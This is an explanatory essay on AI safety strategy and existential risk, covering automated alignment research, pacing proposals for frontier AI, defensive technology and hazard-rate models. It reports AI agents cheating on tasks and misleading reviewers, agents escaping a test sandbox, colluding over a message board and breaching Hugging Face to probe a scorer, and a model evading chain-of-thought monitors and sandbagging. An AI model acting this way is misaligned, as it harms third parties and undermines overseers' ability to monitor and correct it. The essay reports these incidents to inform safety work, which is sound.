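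Carlsmith is especially interested in a "sweet spot" of capability, where AI can greatly improve safety work but can't take power from humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He suggests reaching this range, staying in it as long as possible, and doing an enormous amount of safety work there. This resembles Bostrom's advice to move quickly to a capable system and then pause before full deployment.

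If people can hold AI back only for a limited time, this range seems the best place to do it. An earlier pause would give researchers less capable help, and a later one would leave them working with systems that could take over. But Carlsmith doubts that the amount of time is fixed, because an early pause might give governments and companies practice that makes a later one easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust a plan to race toward dangerous AI and slow down only at the last moment.

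The range may not exist, because AI capable enough to transform safety work might already be able to take over. Developers might also pass through the range too quickly, or fail to get useful work from the AI while in it. The range's limits could differ between tasks, since AI might become useful for negotiating agreements before it becomes useful for alignment research.

Even if the range exists, a protecting superintelligence would probably lie beyond it, since an AI able to hold off the strongest attackers could also do enormous damage. At that level, Carlsmith expects safety to depend at least partly on the AI choosing not to take power. People could therefore prepare for the protecting AI that P3 describes while their AIs are still within the range, but they would also have to solve the harder problem of giving it the right motives before building AIs beyond the range.

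### Research that is hard to check

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* cites a 2024 argument by Connor Leahy and colleagues that people must align AI before they can safely use it to solve alignment. Carlsmith replies that developers only need to start with AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he thinks would be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence.

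People would still have to judge the research. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds: work that aims to raise a number, such as a test score; ordinary science, where experiments can refute a theory; and conceptual work, where people mostly have to judge arguments by thinking them through. Capability research includes a lot of the first kind, while alignment research includes more conceptual work, and human experts already disagree about which conceptual work is good.

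Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first and use the results to find better ways of checking everything else. For instance, AI researchers could deliberately train models with hidden flaws and measure how often a proposed method detects them. This seems promising for flaws people know how to create, but a method could pass every such test and still miss a kind of flaw nobody has thought of.

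In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues worry that an AI helping humans align the next system could make systematic errors that neither it nor the humans notice, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. The team would then launch the next system in the false belief that it was safe. The AI might also sabotage the work, or the team might find no solution and know that it had failed. Unnoticed errors may be the most dangerous of these outcomes for a chain of AI systems that each help align the next, since a team that knows it has failed can stop.

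Another objection is that safety research often improves capability as well. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a forum post, calls most research dual-use in practice. For example, a tool that shows why a model made a mistake may help engineers make the model both safer and more capable. Nielsen raises a commercial version of the same worry, claiming that alignment has sped up the race.

In the example with points, a safety project that raises the safe limit by 6 and capability by 2 still gains 4 points. If it raises both by 5, it gains nothing, and the world reaches dangerous levels sooner. So the objection is strongest against general improvements in reliability, which every company wants, and weaker against work such as testing whether a model will cheat when it appears to be unmonitored.

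### What automated researchers have done

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) offers some evidence about the safety loop. It asks how alignment can keep up when models help develop their successors. Anthropic built AI agents to work on training a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one, and its *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. Their task is close to the problem at each link of the chain.

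In August, the larger study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes, saw its scores on several tests and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluators rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

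The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, the method that scored best also improved results on a test the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared automated researchers with 28 human researchers who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. The humans contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%.

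The comparison was uneven because the human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the best of many noisy scores exaggerates success. If random error typically moved a score by 3 points, the highest-scoring of 150 equally good methods would look about 8 points better than it was.

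The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage because it used a geometric mean, which falls to zero if a method fails to improve the result on even one test. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that the strongest alignment researchers may not have taken part.

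The study does support the narrower claim that AI can search for fixes quickly and cheaply when good tests already exist. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results, which suggests that they didn't need people to choose a direction in this setting, although people had chosen the failures and the tests.

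One experiment came closer to having each model align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, which covered only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The two models were only 2 points apart on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a quarter of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The result is encouraging for small steps between generations, but the experiment didn't test large ones.

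Harder failures would also slow the agents down. Five agents testing 150 methods need 30 rounds, which take 15 hours if each round requires half an hour of training. If a failure appears only after the trained model has worked for three days, the same 30 rounds take 90 days, so safety again depends on calendar time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

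Some of the automated researchers cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 did the final check on each suspicious case, and because the agents ran on the same model, it may have had the same blind spots. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

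### How much of AI research AI now does

The capability loop has started too, although its speed is hard to measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration.

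These figures are compatible. If AI did 26% of a project's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole project would go only 1.35 times as fast. The share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure the time it saves, so 1.35 is only an illustration. But it shows how AI can take over a large part of research before the research speeds up much.

Human review is one of the checks on each new version, but it currently limits the speed of the capability loop, so a company that wants to move faster has a reason to replace its reviewers with AI. That would make sense if AI reviewers found more flaws than people do, but if they found fewer, the company would be producing new versions faster while missing more of their flaws.

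### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

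The agents don't seem to have wanted power for its own sake. Many were given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat. They had already found the answers but believed the automatic scorer would check how they got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

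Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as METR's report, writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong. Another paused to consider whether it had permission, then carried on when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI found that its agents adopted one another's goals too readily.

This matters for plans in which many copies of an AI watch one another. The tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 10,000 were inclined to start something like this, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 would do so. In the tests, others joined once one agent had started, so the failures were far from independent.

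OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model involved had rewarded attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, and that these attempts became more common during the run. A developer who rewards results without noticing how the AI achieved them could therefore make a new version both more capable and less aligned.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp what was happening. Part of the check worked, but its result didn't reach the people who could act on it.

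OpenAI monitors the "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but it wasn't doing so in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after studying the incident, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitoring would have worked. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make this behavior more than 100 times rarer. That is reassuring about the product, but developers also have to test new models without some of those protections to learn what the models can do.

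METR itself had difficulty checking AI at this scale. Its investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at the days around the attack, which left out most of the earlier warnings.

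Anthropic had similar trouble. In July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured security tests. It later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment, and it added tests for the behavior. It also found that one contributing problem, which it calls biased reasoning, had decreased over successive models, probably because of better training. This is some evidence that developers can reduce a failure from one generation to the next, at least once they know about it.

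People discovered these failures and began to correct them, so none was the kind of uncorrected failure that the chain model describes. OpenAI quarantined the main model and paused some of its training. It also prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to more secure systems and kept many other tasks involving its next model, Astra, on hold. But the correction came after the agents had broken into another company. If a protecting superintelligence failed, people might not have time to correct it.

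### Better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and more likely to stay within the limits of its task. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

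However, Astra is also harder to monitor. It has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected. OpenAI calls the change a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in its technical documentation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

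Part of the concern is about Astra's design. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), some of the model's reasoning is not in ordinary language, so people can't read it directly. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited their use of this technique and that the reports had caused undue alarm.

The two findings make each other harder to interpret. Suppose monitors catch 80 of 100 cases of misbehavior by Sol, but flag Astra only 40 times. Astra may have misbehaved 50 times, with the monitors still catching 80%, or 100 times, with the monitors catching only 40%. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, and its monitors examine actions as well as reasoning, so weaker monitoring may not explain the drop. But as monitoring gets weaker, a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence of good behavior.

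OpenAI rightly points out that Astra evaded the monitors mostly when testers told it to, and the company has seen no sign that the model hides messages in ordinary text. These are good reasons not to conclude that Astra is deceiving its developers. They are less reassuring about later versions, because Astra can already evade monitoring and a future model might do so without being told to.

At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope it had been given. OpenAI had judged GPT-6 Astra to be better than its predecessor in this respect, so progress in one version doesn't guarantee a satisfactory result in the next. The tests revealed the problem before release, but they may not reveal it in a version that can tell when it is being tested and has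 a reason to behave well until the test is over.

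## Slowing dangers and speeding defenses

Even a perfectly aligned protecting AI can't save people if a danger reaches attackers before the defense is in place. People could narrow that gap by speeding up particular defenses, delaying particular dangers, or slowing AI development so that factories and governments have time to prepare. In the timing model, these measures change the design time (D), the deployment lag (P) or the diffusion lag (G).

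| Proposal | Who would act | Intended effect on timing |
|---|---|---|
| Develop defenses before the matching dangers | Research funders and companies | Shorter D and P, and longer G if funders also hold back dangerous work |
| Build protective AI tools early | Charities, governments and AI developers | Shorter D and some of P |
| Give defenders strong AI models first | AI developers | Longer G, which defenders use to prepare |
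| Slow the strongest AI | AI developers acting together, or governments | New dangers arrive later, so P can start earlier |
| Police dangerous research | A protecting AI or a world authority | Much longer G, perhaps without end |

### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought that people probably couldn't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that they could affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He argued that they should try to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, for example, he wanted to promote vaccines, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

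The order in which technologies arrive matters because the same invention can be harmless or fatal depending on what people have already invented. Nielsen's example is an effective missile shield, which could come before or after many countries have long-range missiles. But he also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which are extremely difficult to defend against no matter what else people have invented. Bostrom's advice would help with those only by delaying them.

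Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into guidance for funders and governments in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend against it, and substitutes that offer similar benefits with less risk. For example, built-in screening would make a DNA synthesizer safer, a respirator would defend against a pathogen, and a way of making vaccines without growing a dangerous virus would be a substitute. Substitutes give honest users less reason to develop or keep the dangerous technology, so they don't have to beat an attacker.

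Funders have to guess years ahead which research will protect people. Studying the atmosphere of Venus helped protect the ozone layer, but nobody looking for ways to save the ozone layer would have chosen that research. Holding research back is also fragile, because if ten laboratories could make a dangerous discovery and nine decline to, the tenth decides when it arrives. Both problems are smallest late in development, when people can see what a technology is for, but by then there is less time to change the order in which dangers and defenses arrive.

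### Buterin's d/acc and Nielsen's coceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a political form in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He called it "d/acc", with "acc" for acceleration and "d" for defense, as well as decentralization and democracy. He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without requiring anyone to decide who the good guys are. Cleaning indoor air qualifies because it protects everyone in the room, unlike a surveillance network, whose operator chooses whom to protect.

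This could shorten P, because people can install an air filter or secure software without waiting for a central authority. It's less suited to defenses that fail if anyone opts out, such as screening DNA orders. People also tend to buy too little protection when much of the benefit goes to their neighbors, so even a decentralized defense may need public money.

In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin considered what to do if superintelligence might come too soon for these defenses. One option was a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a weekly authorization. Each signature would cover every chip or none, so nobody could switch off a rival's computers and keep their own running. However, manufacturers would have to build this control into chips years in advance,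 and chips without it would keep working.

Nielsen uses "coceleration" to mean speeding up safety along with capability. This won't happen by itself, because companies have little reason to pay for safety that their customers don't demand. Coceleration could also succeed in the laboratory but fail outside it, because faster safety research does little by itself to shorten P.

### Technologies that serve both sides

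All of these proposals are hardest to apply to a technology that helps both attackers and defenders. One way to judge such a technology is to identify the slow step for each side. A better AI model for designing viral proteins could save at most two days on a vaccine like Moderna's for covid-19. If it also let someone engineer a virus six months sooner, the exposure window would grow by nearly six months. For a virus like HIV, where vaccine design is the slow step, the same model might be well worth the risk.

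Tools that find software flaws are a more promising defense if defenders get them first, because only defenders want to fix the flaws. Respirators and air filters are even more promising, because they do little to help anyone make a pathogen.

The Course Correct objects even to some purely protective technologies. It criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety mainly requires speeding up defensive technologies until defenders have the advantage. The earlier example of a walled country, whose new walls made a neighbor's pathogen safer to use, shows one way this can go wrong. Missile defenses are a real example, since a state that can stop a weakened retaliation has less reason to fear starting a nuclear war.

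A second problem is that in a conflict between states, either one might attack. Suppose that country A must spend $3 on an attack for every $1 that B spends on defense, but B needs only $1 for an attack for every $6 that A spends on defense. Multiplying the two ratios gives

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A product below 1 means that both countries get more for their money by attacking. To match a dollar of the other's spending, each must spend twice as much on defense as it would on attack. B has this incentive even though its defenses are excellent. If A fortifies its border until defense costs it no more than attack costs B, the product rises to 3 and both get more for their money by defending.

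The newsletter accepts defensive technology but calls for choosing defenses carefully and putting more work into alliances and into institutions that investigate and stop threats. Its critique is strongest for rival governments. It is weaker for a cult with a pathogen, because everyone knows who the attacker is and the cult won't be deterred by retaliation. Masks and clean air remain a good investment against that danger.

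### A century in a decade

Faster technology gives institutions less time to make any of these choices. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought consider what would happen if a century of technological progress took about a decade. They ask readers to imagine the past hundred years happening at that pace, while people still thought and governed at their old speed. The three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to Hiroshima would shrink to less than four months, and the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis to little more than one day. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the deliberations during the crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

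In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that aligned superintelligence can't be left to handle all of these problems, because some will arrive before it does and some opportunities will have closed by then. For instance, rival countries may find it easier to agree on how to share power before they know which of them will have the most. So some preparation for the period after P3 comes true has to happen beforehand.

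Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, also writing for Forethought, suggest using AI to close part of the gap. Their *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up the development of tools that help people forecast, negotiate, automate alignment research or watch for new pathogens. Developers could collect the right training data, devote more computing power to these uses, and prepare organizations to adopt the tools. Having the tools a few months earlier could matter a great deal if the most dangerous period is short. A forecasting tool would give defenders earlier warning, and a negotiating tool could shorten P where governments' failure to agree causes the delay.

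Attackers can also use some of these tools. Conspirators could use negotiation tools to reach agreements, and a system that predicts where an outbreak would spread fastest could help someone choose where to start it. In other cases, companies would soon build the tool anyway, so a charity that funded it would make it available only weeks sooner. The most promising tools are those that attackers can't use much and companies have little reason to build, such as software for verifying treaties.

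### Letting defenders go first

Staged access means giving a strong model to selected users before everyone else, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The head start protects only people whose defenses are in place before it ends.

Staged access also lets AI companies decide who counts as a defender. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that after Amodei's appeal to slow down in September 2026, Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would delay misuse by outsiders, but the companies would still face the dangers of their own models, and the gap in power between them and everyone else would grow. Restricted access protects people only if it is temporary and defenders outside the companies can use the delay to prepare.

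### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown but didn't call for one yet, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

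Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that companies might have to pace AI to give "enough time for society to harden around these new capability levels", according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Amodei called for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), citing AI's growing role in building its successors and the breach of Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous systems behave. Now, he argued, an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

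His plan had three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Those governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps depend on governments. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help in an emergency but doesn't slow AI development.

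On November 30 Amodei followed with a legislative proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One of its five principles is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After a company builds a much more capable model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that the model could do safety work in the meantime, and that regulators could block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose values for those thresholds.

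The faster development already is, the more the waiting period slows it. If a new generation takes six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days makes it take a third to a half longer. If AI could build a successor in a day, the same wait would limit development to about four to six generations a year. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would allow about 24 generations a year. Neither rule limits how large each improvement is, and the older model can continue its research during the wait.

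### What the companies have done

Anthropic also put off the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. Earlier in November, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, the company gives up as much progress in six weeks as it would have in nearly twelve weeks before.

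OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September but later announced even more powerful ones, as Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. This is a sensible place to start because Astra is much harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI called for common standards partly because its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

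The evaluators have had less access than Amodei promised. Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have given them some access, but not the full access an employee would have, partly to protect trade secrets.

Many critics consider the whole approach too weak, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cites several of them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in the proposal would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically, and the arithmetic of the waiting period largely supports him. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until there are comprehensive federal rules. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that regulators can tell which models are dangerous, and fear that companies would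 carry on as before with official approval.

Other critics distrust the people who would set the pace. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI says that Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, which did none of what Amodei now recommends. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. A leader does have an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. That is a good reason to have someone else set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe. Amodei himself says that self-regulation isn't enough.

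### The case against delay

Delay does real harm, and Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, doesn't deny it. About 60 million people die each year, or 7 million in six weeks. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of deaths, and a six-week delay in AI postpones this by six weeks, the delay leads to about 700,000 more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it still saves more lives than it loses, in expectation, if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.009 percentage points.

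Other dangers also continue during a delay. At the hazard rate of 0.1% a year from the earlier worked example, six weeks adds about 0.012 percentage points of risk, if AI would otherwise have removed that hazard. To make up for both losses, safety work during the delay must remove about 0.02 points of risk, or nearly 2 points if the delay lasts ten years. A short pause is therefore easy to justify for anyone who thinks AI carries a risk of several percent and that researchers will use the time well, but a long one requires much more confidence in what they will achieve.

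The number of lives lost may be lower than this, because the slow trials and factories that hold up defenses also hold up cures. If a drug needs eight years of testing, a model that arrives six weeks later may delay the drug by less than six weeks.

The most difficult objection to slowing is that rivals may not slow too. If a careful company has a four-month lead and waits six weeks, the lead falls to about two and a half months. The company gains time to make its own model safe, but attackers can still get a rival's model on the original date. Defenders who needed the careful company's model therefore have less time to use it before then. A delay by one company helps with misalignment much more than with misuse, though it also postpones misuse to the extent that rivals depend on copying the leader.

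Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He wants limits on AI chip exports and better protection against model theft to keep China from overtaking the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If he is right, the bigger obstacle is competition between American companies, which the US government could restrain.

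### An AI that restrains research

A protecting AI could in principle restrain dangerous technologies itself. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people that would delay superintelligence until they understood it better. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a large force of robots, and stop people from developing technologies that threatened humanity. Its design would prevent it from rapidly improving its own intelligence and require it to give up control within 200 years. Goertzel thought the idea deserved serious consideration but was not sure that anyone should build such a system.

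In the timing model, the nanny would make G very long for every danger it could recognize. It could even deal with dominant recipes for ruin, which no ordinary defense can stop. But its builders would first have to solve much of the alignment problem for a system with the means to rule the world. The nanny's obligation to give up control is especially hard to guarantee, because after a few decades there might be nobody left who could enforce it.

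Bostrom's version relies on governments. To illustrate what preventive policing might require in a vulnerable world, he described everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyze the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behavior. He did not recommend building such a system now and warned that one that makes totalitarianism easy is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way.

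Such a system would also make many mistakes. Suppose one person in a million would destroy civilization, which is 8,000 people worldwide. If the AI catches 99% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else each year, it misses 80 guilty people and flags 8 million innocent ones. Officers could clear most of the innocent, but missing 80 could be fatal if one person with a recipe for ruin is enough to destroy civilization. Where a danger depends on a few essential materials or machines, controlling those would probably catch more attackers with far less intrusion.

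A single authority would also have to stop governments from racing one another. Bostrom calls any world order with a single highest decision-making body a singleton, whether that body is a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI. A singleton could end arms races and enforce a ban everywhere. The economist Bryan Caplan regards world government as one of the greatest dangers. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), he put the chance that a worldwide totalitarian regime will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years at 5%. He argued that past regimes weakened partly because people could compare them with freer countries, which would not exist under a world government.

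AI may strengthen Caplan's argument. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate, and that AI could replace those people. A robot army that reliably obeys one person would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers can. According to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman also warns against concentrating AI power among a few, though his own company would be one of them.

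Permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so the risk that a world authority becomes one has to be added to the risks that remain under its protection. Suppose humanity faces a 10% risk this century and a world authority would cut it to 2%. If the authority has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, the total risk falls to about 7%. If that chance is 10%, the total rises to about 12%, which is worse than having no authority. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, which favors powers that are narrow and easy to revoke. Inspectors who can stop a training run, or chips that need a weekly signature from three independent bodies, would give less protection than such an authority but would leave people able to correct a mistake.

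## Whether the danger ever falls close to zero

Even if a protecting AI got humanity through the coming decades, a small danger that never went away would eventually prove fatal. At a constant 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is 37% over 1,000 years and less than 0.005% over 10,000. If the same hazard rate instead halves every century, the cumulative risk is

X = 0.001 × 100/ln 2 ≈ 0.144

and the chance of surviving forever is about 87%.

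| Hazard rate, starting at 0.1% a year | Survive 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 100,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | Under 0.005% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| Halves every 1,000 years | 49% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Halves every century | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Halves every century until it reaches 0.001% a year, then stays there | 86% | 79% | 32% | 0% |

A hazard rate stuck at 0.001% a year would be hard to tell from complete safety, because people would have a 99% chance of going 1,000 years without a catastrophe. That rate would be a huge improvement for anyone who cares mainly about the next 10,000 years. Lasting survival, though, requires every danger that contributes to the hazard rate to keep shrinking.

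The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, calculates how much the benefit of reducing existential risk now depends on whether the risk later falls. Many people who worry about existential risk put it at around 20% this century. If it were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about four more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, would add just a tenth of a century on average, since a later catastrophe would soon undo the gain. If the risk instead stays at 20% for two centuries and then drops to 0.01% a century, the same cut adds about 160 centuries. If it takes 20 centuries to drop, the cut adds only three.

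Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall close to zero. People think the risk is high because new technologies are so destructive. Future technologies will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects lasting safety needs to explain what will reverse the trend.

### Whether rich societies buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that wealth could reverse it. They add a government to their model in which only the technology level matters. A now also stands for the most that society could consume if it gave up nothing for safety. The government chooses x, the share of this that people actually consume, so consumption is C = A × x. Society gives up the rest by banning risky ways of producing things, or by paying for protection such as monitoring for new pathogens. The hazard rate is

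δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how fast technology raises the danger if x doesn't change, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it.

In the worked example, α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubles its technology and puts the whole gain into safety therefore keeps its old standard of living and halves its hazard rate. If β were not greater than α, the hazard rate would not fall even if society spent every gain on safety. People could then escape catastrophe only by letting consumption shrink to nothing, which would itself destroy civilization.

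Nobody has measured α or β, just as nobody knows how productive safety research is in Gan's model of AI development.

Even if safety is affordable, people have to want it enough to pay. This depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to C^(−γ). If γ is 1.5, doubling consumption makes an extra dollar worth a little over a third as much. On a scale where death counts as 0, the value of a year of life is then

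u = 2 − 2/√C

Life is worth 1 to someone who consumes 4 units and 1.5 to someone who consumes 16. No amount of consumption raises this value to 2, so the person with 16 units could gain less than 0.5 by consuming more but would lose 1.5 by dying. Rich people therefore have little to gain from more consumption and much to lose from a catastrophe.

The government sets x so that slightly more consumption would bring exactly as much benefit as harm. Once it has begun to make sacrifices, this means that

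C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

where v is the value of civilization's future. If γ is greater than 1, v levels off while the left-hand side keeps shrinking as consumption grows, so the hazard rate δ has to fall. With γ at 1.5, it eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. If γ is less than 1, v grows as fast as the left-hand side and the hazard rate settles at a constant level. In the borderline case of γ = 1, it falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for the total to be finite. So in this model humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1.

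The government can end up on a fatal path without making a mistake. With γ at 0.5 and the example's other values unchanged, it would accept a permanent hazard rate of 0.5% a year, and civilization would last about another 200 years on average. It would consider this worthwhile because it discounts the future by 2% a year.

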